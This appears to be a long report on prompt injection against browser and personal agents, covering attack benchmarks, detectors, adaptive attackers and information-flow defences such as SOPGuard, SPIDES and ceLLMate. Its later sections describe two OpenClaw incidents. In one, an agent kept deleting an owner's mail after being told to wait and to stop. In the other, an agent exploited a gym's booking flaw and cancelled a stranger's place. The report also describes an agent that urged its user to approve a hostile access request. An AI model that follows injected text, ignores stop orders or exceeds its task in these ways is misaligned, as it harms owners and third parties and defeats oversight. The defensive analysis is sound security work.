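PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, produced higher rates for some of the same models. PromptArmor took long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The intended outcomes included data theft and ransomware. All models ran at medium effort, and PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each test case.

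| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 0% in the browser scenarios, 2.0% in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% in PromptArmor's. None of these is the model's true rate, because PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against frontier models and sells protection against such attacks, while a developer may train its models on attacks that resemble those in its own evaluations. The margins of error are also too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2.

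The differences further down the table are large enough to matter to an owner choosing a model for an agent such as OpenClaw. Newer models aren't always safer. More attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, did no better than Opus 5 from July.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A browser can also screen each page before the agent's model reads it. Perplexity does this in production, and researchers there and at Purdue University used the results to build a benchmark, described in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark is built from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of which use injections found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection. Without this pairing,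 a detector could score well by learning which topics or page layouts tend to go with attacks.

The team asked general-purpose models to classify the pages and also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code websites use to deliver them. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so the share of missed attacks can be calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report.

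| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% |

The general-purpose models either flagged many harmless pages or, like Opus 5.5, missed many attacks. Ordinary pages are full of instructions to the reader, such as "click here to continue", which a detector has to distinguish from orders to the agent. BrowseSafe-Guard largely avoided both errors and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. However, it had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

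Even a false-alarm rate of 1.4% is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile and an agent reads 100,000 pages. BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 hostile pages and flag about 1,350 harmless ones, so 93% of its alarms would be false. GPT-6 Astra, used as the detector, would flag about 14,300 harmless pages. Li and colleagues call this base-rate problem a major obstacle to using detectors, because an agent that discards every flagged page becomes much less useful.

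The way Chen and colleagues built their collection points to the same difficulty. The deployed agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The team added pages that matched simple text patterns, removed duplicates and had three models vote on whether each page tried to redirect an agent. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if all of them had come from the classifier, roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged would have failed the vote. Some of the rejected pages may have been real attacks, but probably not most of them.

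Some agents read a page as HTML and others as Markdown, a simplified text version, and the format also affects how many attacks detectors catch. Although the injection was present in both, the detection rate was 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown for subtle attacks, such as text that changes the agent's stated preferences, but only 4 points lower for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

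A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same hostile pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once assigning an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged that page when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. A separate check before the task therefore has some value even when it uses the same model, because it may detect injections that the model would follow during the task.

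### Attackers who revise their text

Most of the injections that Chen and colleagues found on live websites were weak. In a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only when software verified that it had reached its goal, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model.

The researchers then used an automated attacker to revise each text. After every failure, one model analyzed the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

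| Agent's model | Original text | After revision | After revision, where the goal required a change such as a sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

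The original attack texts succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but attackers who could revise them defeated it on almost two thirds of the tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite, had already shown that a defence may withstand a fixed set of attacks but still fail against someone who adapts to it. This is a reason to discount any low figure from a test that replays old attacks.

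The last column matters most to an owner who worries about sent messages and altered accounts, and the two strongest models did much better there. The remaining attacks only had to change the agent's answer, but they can cost money too. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys from one seller even though another offers the same quality for less. If a product page gets a shopping agent to recommend the more expensive item, the owner may approve the purchase without learning why the agent preferred it.

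The experiment gave its automated attacker detailed feedback on each failed attempt, an advantage that someone planting a comment on Reddit lacks because they can't watch a stranger's browser. But they can install the same browser, refine the attack on their own copy, and post only the finished text. None of the seven models was among the newest of late 2026, which would probably have resisted the attacks better.

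Anthropic tested the Claude for Chrome browser extension with its own adaptive attacker, which tried and combined many techniques known to work. It compared the model alone with the model plus older and newer safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a resulting attack success rate of 1%, which it describes as a meaningful risk, and says the problem remains unsolved.

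### What a one per cent success rate means over time

An owner's agent reads pages all year, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds matters more than the rate for a single page. If each hostile page succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* hostile pages is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten hostile pages, 50% after 69, and 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

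The calculation includes only hostile pages, and most pages are harmless. An agent that visits the same few shops may not encounter 100 injections in years, whereas one that reads all incoming mail might reach that number much sooner.

The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently is the weaker one. If 100 websites carry copies of the same text, and the agent's model reliably resists that text, the hundredth copy adds little risk. In the extreme case, where a given text always works or never does, the chance of a successful attack stays at 1% however many copies the agent reads.

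Repeating an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 helped the attacker much less than the formula predicts. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once about 79% of the time, and 200 would be practically certain to succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Presumably, some attacks succeeded early while others kept failing against the same obstacle.

Dependence can also increase the owner's risk. An attacker who finds a text that works can put it on many pages, and an agent that follows one copy will probably follow the next. Every other owner of the same agent is also exposed. Revising the text also raises *p*, so 63% is not an upper limit.

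Different models share weaknesses too. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the attacker succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant, failed on 314 tasks, and all six others also failed on 284 of those. The attacker tailored the text to each model, so a single text might not have deceived them all. Still, an owner who adds a second model to check the first should expect less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

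## Rules that limit where a browser agent may carry data

Training and detection make attacks less likely to succeed, but some still do, so several research groups restrict what the model can do when an attack succeeds. Many of their systems use information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its label forbids.

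### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts, but not an agent that reads one site and types into another. If an agent reads a bank statement and later fills in a form on another site, the statement is still in its context, and the agent can type the balance into the form as a person would. The browser doesn't block this because no script on one site has read data from the other.

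Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often attackers can exploit this in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They built imitation pages of two kinds: pages that hold private data, such as bank accounts and pharmacy records, and pages that accept text, such as Reddit threads and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task that involved the private data. It then moved to a second site, which contained an injected instruction to write that data into the page. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

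OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit pages, depending on the kind of data, and in 81% to 100% on Google Forms. The rate may be higher on forms because the attacker controlled the whole page, and a form that asks for personal details looks normal. After an automated attacker revised the injected text, the Reddit rates rose to between 31% and 73%.

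Data also crossed between sites without an attacker. When one site's page was embedded in another's and the user asked for a written summary of everything visible, BrowserOS copied the private data from the embedded page in every run. It leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

### SOPGuard: asking before data changes sites

To stop these leaks, Wang and colleagues extended the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Their system, SOPGuard, works in four steps:

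1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label naming the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, its model identifies which stored items it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, a pop-up names the sites involved, and the user approves or denies the transfer.

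Nobody has to write a policy for each site, because the page's address supplies the label. SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero, with and without an attacker, and made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. Task scores did not change measurably, but BrowserOS scored only 0.16 to 0.53 out of 1 on the three general benchmarks even without SOPGuard, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

Step 2 is the weak point because the model that an attacker may have fooled also decides which labels apply. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the model's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels, and attacks aimed at this step raised the leak rate only slightly. Still, SOPGuard is not fully deterministic. Labelling all new text with every site visited so far would remove the dependence on the model but would also produce many unnecessary pop-ups.

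### ceLLMate: permitting only the actions a task needs

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension, ceLLMate, that checks which action the agent is about to take, whereas SOPGuard checks where text came from. The extension examines the request that the browser sends to a website, because rules about clicks are hard to write. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it. In an early test, an agent that was not allowed to navigate to a site reached it through a search engine instead. A request to place an order has a recognisable form no matter how the agent reached the button.

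The system needs work from websites before a user can benefit:

1. A site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as viewing the cart or placing an order.
2. The developers, or another trusted party, write policies for those actions. One policy might allow orders up to a set amount.
3. The user describes a task. A language model that sees only this description and the available policies selects the fewest permissions the task needs.
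4. The user reviews and confirms the selection, which then stays fixed.
5. The extension blocks every request that the selected policies do not allow.

The model in step 3 never reads web pages, so injected text cannot widen the permissions.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a site for software developers, where the user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. Because the scripts imitated an agent already under the attacker's control, there is no natural success rate without the defence for comparison. The goals came from a benchmark whose own injected texts succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models tested.

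All 12 attacks also needed actions outside the user's task. The result confirms that the extension enforces its rules, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use permitted actions. If the agent is allowed to comment on an issue, ceLLMate does not check what the comment contains.

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose permissions for ceLLMate. The models chose correctly in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of site. For shopping tasks with a condition such as a maximum price, they chose both the permissions and the values correctly in 81% to 97% of cases. Some errors gave the agent too much access and others too little. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load with ceLLMate. The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under it.

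The user normally approves once, at the start, but has to describe the task precisely. "Purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions because it doesn't name a shop. Websites have more work to do than users. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covered 51 functions of that one site.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Neither system stops a stranger's text from influencing the agent's decisions. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents this by dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and never reads untrusted content, and the other reads that content but cannot call tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, the design builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

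Suppose the owner asks an agent to send the latest invoice to their accountant. The planning model writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the file. A hostile email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it, but the email could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore stores each value with a record that determines how the agent may use it, and ordinary program code checks these records before each tool call.

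*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on a standard prompt-injection benchmark for agents, CaMeL was substantially more secure than defences such as marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight defences in its tests. CaMeL is still mainly a research design, and other groups are extending it to teams of agents and to formal verification.

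It is poorly suited to a browser because its checks assume that each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email. A browser's click tool can follow a link or close an account. A single page can also mix a shop's prices with strangers' reviews.

### SPIDES: labels for trust and for readers

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to browsers by giving each part of a web page two labels. The integrity label records whether the site's operator vouches for the text, as with a price, or whether an outsider may have written it, as with a review. The reader label records whether everyone may receive the text or only the user and certain sites.

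Site operators write these labels into their pages, and the user keeps a list of the sites whose labels to trust. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. It then works as follows:

1. When the agent opens a page, SPIDES replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders. On a product page, the agent can read the price but not the reviews or the saved card number.
2. If the task requires hidden text, the agent can pass it to a separate model that has no tools, or it can reveal the text to itself.
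3. Revealed text passes its labels to the agent's whole context. After the agent reads a review, the context stays untrusted, and after it reads private text, the context keeps that text's limits on readers.
4. Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels against its rules. If the action breaks a rule, the user has to approve it.

There are two conditions. The first, *trusted action*, requires that neither the context nor the data in the action contains untrusted text. The second, *permitted flow*, requires that

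destination ∈ R(context) ∩ R(data)

where R is the set of permitted readers. The destination must be allowed to receive both what the agent has read and what it is about to send.

Clicks and form submissions on a trusted site must meet the first condition, because they may use the user's account. Filling in a field without submitting it has to meet only one of the two conditions. The same rule applies to actions on untrusted sites, where SPIDES assumes the user has no account.

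The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate a very strong attacker, the test software replaced the next actions of the agent's main model with the attacker's whenever an injected instruction reached that model. The results measure how well the rules work once an attacker has fooled the model. The overall rates below combine the paper's separate figures for different types of attack and task.

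| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES | Tasks completed: no defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 58% | 0% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 58% | 0% | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 53% | 0% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 66% | 0% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 73% | 0% | 89% | 90% | 82% |

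SOPGuard did much worse here than in its own tests because 26 of the 56 attacks stayed within one site, and half of all the attacks aimed at an unwanted action rather than a leak. In one same-site attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard let the leak through in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked the leak in every run. It would have let the agent type the address into the profile, but not click the button to publish it.

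SOPGuard also interrupted harmless transfers. To check a discount, an agent had to take a product's name from one site and look up its usual price on another. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES did so in four.

Some attacks supplied false data that the agent needed for its task, without including any instruction. A related defence called UCM hides strangers' text but lets the agent use short answers extracted from it, such as a number. It stopped every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the false-data attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test included only six such attacks, so these rates are rough.

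SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the five models. Completion rose with Claude Opus 5.5 because SPIDES hid from the main model some of the passwords and phishing messages that had led the provider's safety filters to refuse some tasks. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated price of running a task, from $0.17–0.66 to $0.37–1.42.

Users had to give an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 with SOPGuard. The test assumed a user who recognises every unsafe request, which is unrealistic because people routinely approve prompts.

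The 0% result also depends on correct labels. If a shop marks its reviews as trusted, SPIDES will show them to the agent and let it act on them. Zverev and colleagues argue that the labels resemble the accessibility information many sites already provide. But users can't add the labels themselves, so SPIDES would protect few people until large mail providers and shops adopted it.

### A one-time code under an information-flow rule

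Suppose an owner asks a SPIDES agent to look for a delivery notice in their mail and then buy coffee from an online marketplace that is already open in another tab. While searching the mail, the agent reads a message from the owner's bank containing a one-time code. On the marketplace, it then opens a seller's page that contains a request for the code.

The mail provider labels the message untrusted, because anyone can write to the mailbox, and lists only the owner and the mail site as readers. When the agent reads the code, both labels pass to its context. Typing the code into the marketplace page fails the first condition because the context is untrusted, and the second because the marketplace isn't on the reader list. SPIDES stops the action and asks the owner.

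The reader label is decisive here. If it had included the marketplace, the agent could have typed in the code despite the untrusted context.

Now suppose the marketplace itself sent the code, and the owner wants the agent to sign in with it. The message has the same labels and the code takes the same route, so SPIDES stops this action too. The owner must approve the typing and then the click that submits the form. A mail provider could add the sender's site to the reader list, but the click would still need approval because the context remains untrusted. SOPGuard would also interrupt both transfers, since the code comes from one site and goes to another.

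ceLLMate would handle the example differently. If the task names only the marketplace, the agent can't open the mailbox at all, which stops the theft and also the legitimate sign-in. If the task names both sites and the policies allow the necessary requests, ceLLMate has no rule that would stop either code.

The first condition in SPIDES also fails to prevent some of the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the mail provider verifies that the bank sent the message and labels it trusted. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, it is allowed to type the code into a field on any site, even one missing from the reader list. The rule relies on an agent free of outside influence doing what its owner wants. This is reasonable against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect an owner whose agent picks the wrong form.

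### Chrome's agent and the Rule of Two

Google has built a looser set of limits into Chrome, a consumer product. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two main limits, the first of which is a second model called the User Alignment Critic. The critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. It receives only a description of the action and no raw web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration.

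The second limit, Agent Origin Sets, restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The agent may read some of these sites, and may also click and type on others. A checking function that never sees web content decides which sites to add. Advertisements and other embedded content from unrelated sites stay hidden from the model. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an invented one could contain private data.

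Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before it buys something or sends a message, although Parker says only that it "will try to".

Google began launching the agent, called auto browse, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google Cloud describes both the critic and the site limits as part of auto browse. Unlike the full design, the first version of the site limits tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type.

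In the one-time code example, the mailbox and the marketplace are both relevant to the task, so the site limits would let the agent carry the code between them. The critic might detect that buying coffee doesn't require a bank code, but it is a model and can be wrong. Parker reports no attack success rate for the critic or for the design as a whole. The design requires less of websites than SPIDES does, so it can protect people sooner, though with weaker guarantees.

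The Agents Rule of Two is a guideline for developers that allows an agent only two of three risky properties in a session. In Meta's examples, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could read all mail but send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details would need confirmation for every booking or deposit.

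An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently switch off outside communication before opening private files. SPIDES applies a similar idea automatically by restricting what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text.

Meta presented the rule in October 2025 as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Models have improved greatly since then, but they aren't yet reliable, because attackers who revise their texts still succeed too often. Meta acknowledged that the rule is poorly suited to some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, because nobody is present to approve their actions.

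### Access requests that the task never named

An attacker can sometimes get data without the agent carrying it anywhere. Many services have a consent screen where the owner can let an outside app read their files or mail. Once someone clicks the approval button, the app can collect the data itself, even after the agent has finished.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to click an approval button. The agents used an open-source browser framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and ran on imitation sites where the user was already logged in. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on that page described approving an access request on another site as a necessary step. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address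 where the service would send the account's billing notifications.

The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, giving an approval in 53 and registering the outside address in 20. They never attempted it in the 92 runs with a harmless note.

Hossen then added an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access. The agent still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. In an earlier version of the pages, hidden code marked the note as untrusted and the wording matched the instruction more closely. The agent approved the request in only 1 of 10 runs on that version. A developer who tested only the earlier version would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

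The proposed defence puts the check on the server of the service that grants access. Hossen calls it an authority envelope gate:

1. Before the agent starts, software records exactly what the user's task authorises, such as a named app and a named account. For a task that only asks for a summary, the record is empty.
2. The service receives this record through a channel that web pages cannot alter.
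3. When an approval arrives, the service compares it with the record and rejects it unless the details match.

With the gate in place, the agents still tried to grant access in all 70 attack runs. Some tried again after a rejection, making 103 requests in total, and the service rejected every one. The action went through in all 73 runs where the task did name it.

It matters exactly which account the task names. When the page requested access to a different one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the gate stopped it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

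The agent's report to its user was less reliable than the gate. In 49 of the 53 blocked approval attacks, the agent recommended in its final answer that the user approve the access request. The gate would not stop a user who followed this advice, because it does not apply to the user's own clicks.

The 73 successes do not show a typical success rate, because each scenario used one direct and clearly visible note. A less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs. The gate's perfect record is also limited evidence, because the software that read the user's task recognised only the two forms of authorised request used in the experiment. Ordinary requests vary much more, and misreading one would block a wanted action or allow an unwanted one. A real service would also have to detect when an agent, not the account holder, was using the browser.

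SOPGuard would probably miss this attack, because it checks text that the agent types, and the approval is a click. ceLLMate should block it if the permissions selected for the task do not include approving access. If the site has labelled the note as untrusted, SPIDES should hide the note or require approval for the click.

### Wanted and unwanted purchases on the same site

Labels can follow data between sites, but they don't record what the owner wants from each site. A SPIDES reader list names sites rather than people, so it can't always distinguish a message to the right friend from one to the wrong friend on the same social network.

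Purchases raise the same difficulty. Suppose the grocery agent described earlier repeats last week's order from the shop's order history, but that order was for the dinner for fourteen. The shop vouches for its order history and prices, and it is allowed to receive the owner's address and card details. Every label is correct and no untrusted text has influenced the agent, so SPIDES lets the order through without asking the owner. SOPGuard doesn't ask either, because the data stays on one site.

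ceLLMate can at least limit the damage. Meng and colleagues describe a policy that allows an order only if the total is below $50. An agent could get around it by placing two orders of $49, so they add a counter that permits only one. The agent can still spend $49 on the wrong groceries.

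## OpenClaw: a deleted inbox and a gym booking

In 2026, two OpenClaw owners reported that their agents had caused harm by mistake, with no attacker involved. One agent deleted mail that its owner had only asked it to sort through. The other, while looking for a place in a gym class, reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list.

### Three minutes in Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had spent weeks using an OpenClaw agent on what she called a toy inbox. The agent suggested messages to archive or delete and waited for approval. In February 2026, Yue asked it to do the same with her real inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

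The agent started deleting mail anyway. Yue was away from the Mac mini that ran it and could only send it chat messages from her phone. Her screenshot, which Willison reposted, covers about three minutes:

- At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what was going on and what it was doing.
- At 6:01, she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02, she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

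The agent kept issuing commands. Its comment on one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Neither says whether Yue recovered any messages. The word "trash" in the commands suggests that any deleted messages went to Gmail's bin, which keeps them for 30 days.

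A sandbox would not have helped, for the reason Tachyon gave: the agent used a mail connection that Yue had set up for it.

### How compaction can drop an instruction

Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, this happens automatically by default, and recent messages stay unchanged. The full conversation remains on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Other agents also compact sessions. Docker's agent does so at about 90% of the context window, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*.

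An instruction from the start of a session is among the oldest text, so it is among the first to be summarized. A summary such as "the user wants old mail cleared out" would keep the goal but omit the condition. Yue's account fits this explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

The toy inbox was probably too small to cause compaction. Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, the harness compacts at 90%, and an average email takes up 500 tokens. A test inbox of 50 emails would use only 25,000 tokens, while compaction in a real inbox would begin after about 360 emails. Weeks of success on the small inbox showed that the agent obeyed an instruction in its context, but not that the instruction would still be there after compaction. A better test would have filled the context with copies of old mail until compaction occurred, then checked whether the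 agent still waited for approval.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but nobody has confirmed it. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs or investigation by OpenClaw's developers are public.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files before compaction. This may preserve a condition like Yue's, but only if the model treats it as important. After the deletions, the agent wrote an apology and saved a rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". A rule in a memory file should last longer than one in a chat, but the model might still not follow it.

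### Why the stop messages failed

The agent may well have ignored Yue's messages because of how OpenClaw handles chat. Certain phrases make the software itself abort the agent's run, while other messages go to the model as ordinary conversation. Compaction doesn't explain the behavior, since it leaves recent text intact.

According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop the agent. Both match what Yue had typed. The notes don't mention her, but Openclaw Newsletter listed the release in the same issue as the news about her inbox. If the software had not recognised these phrases before, her messages would have reached the model as ordinary text. The model would have read them only when the harness next ran it, and might not have followed them. "Stop" on its own might have worked, because CoClaw reports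 that OpenClaw's documentation described it as a way to interrupt the agent.

The new version still requires the whole message to match a stop phrase. This prevents "stop at the pharmacy on the way" from ending a task, but someone watching their mail disappear may not remember the right words. The notes don't list "Stop don't do anything" as a stop phrase. A stop button would avoid the problem.

The most dependable way to stop an agent works even if its computer doesn't respond. The owner can open their Google account settings on a phone and remove the agent's access to Gmail. The agent may keep running, but its requests to the mailbox should soon fail.

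### Instructions and permission gates

Yue's instruction was a request to the model. A permission gate could have enforced the same condition in software by blocking every deletion until Yue approved a list of messages. Compaction changes the model's context but not the gate's rule. The gate would also have worked if the instruction had stayed in context and the model had misinterpreted it.

Josh Devon made this argument in a comment on Krebs's article, and recommended an OpenClaw extension that checks tool calls against fixed policies. Devon's team released the extension, so Devon has an interest in recommending it, but the technical point is sound. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation already described Lobster, a tool that holds planned actions until the user approves them. Nothing public indicates that Yue was using it.

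Yue's screenshot shows the agent using a general tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Such a gate is hard to build on that tool because it has to recognise a deletion however the command is written, including inside a script. It is easier to give the agent a mail tool with separate functions for reading and deleting, and put the gate on the delete function. The owner can also have the mail provider enforce the limit on deletion.

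### What Gmail's permissions can enforce

Most large services use a standard called OAuth to let outside apps access an account without the owner's password. The owner approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the app receives a token, a digital key that works only for those permissions. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs.

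Gmail's main scopes are broad:

| Scope | What the app can do |
|---|---|
| Metadata | See senders, subjects and labels, but not the text of messages |
| Read-only | Read all mail and change nothing |
| Compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| Modify | Read, send, label and archive mail, and move it to the bin |
| Full access | All of this, and delete mail permanently |

Archiving and binning need the same scope, so an owner can't allow one and forbid the other. Each scope also applies to the whole mailbox. An owner can't use a scope to hide messages from the bank or to require approval for each deletion.

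Even so, Gmail's permissions could have prevented the deletions. The table compares five controls that Yue might have used.

| Control | Effect on Yue's inbox | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent could suggest deletions but not make them | Yue would have to delete the mail herself |
| Draft-only mode | The agent could read mail and write drafts, but not delete anything | Gmail's compose scope also allows sending, so other software would have to block that |
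| Recoverable bin | Yue could restore deleted messages for 30 days | She would have to notice in time and tell the agent's deletions from her own |
| Limit of ten deletions an hour | The agent could delete at most ten messages before Yue reached the computer | Deleting 2,000 messages with her approval would take more than eight days |
| Independent stop control | Deletion would end soon after Yue noticed it | Messages deleted before then would still be in the bin |

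Read-only access fits this task best, because Yue had asked only for suggestions. After reviewing them, she could have deleted the messages herself or granted the modify scope for a single session. The other controls are more useful when an agent needs to change the mailbox. The bin is valuable then because it works even if nobody anticipated the mistake, and an app with the modify scope can't delete a message permanently.

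Google checks the scope on its own servers, so the agent can't get around it by rewriting a command. But the protection fails if the agent can find a broader token on the same computer or use a browser that is logged in to Gmail. Read-only access also doesn't keep mail private, since an agent that can read a message may repeat it elsewhere.

### The gym waiting list

The second incident happened in April 2026, and ABC News in Australia made it public on 10 August. The owner, whom ABC called Andrew, works in the AI industry and had already used OpenClaw for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, SigmaLive's reprint of a BBC report.

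Andrew first asked the agent to book a popular class. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking system and reserved places further ahead than the rules allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the bookings were months beyond the limit, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports several weeks.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked the agent about moving to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place to test whether the system would allow it, and that Andrew was now third. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write a report to warn the gym about the weakness.

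Sources differ on the wording of the second request. In the account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew asked whether the move was possible. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* says that he asked the agent to move him. If he only asked a question, the agent should have answered without changing anything. But Andrew already knew that the agent had broken the booking rules once, and he didn't tell it to stop.

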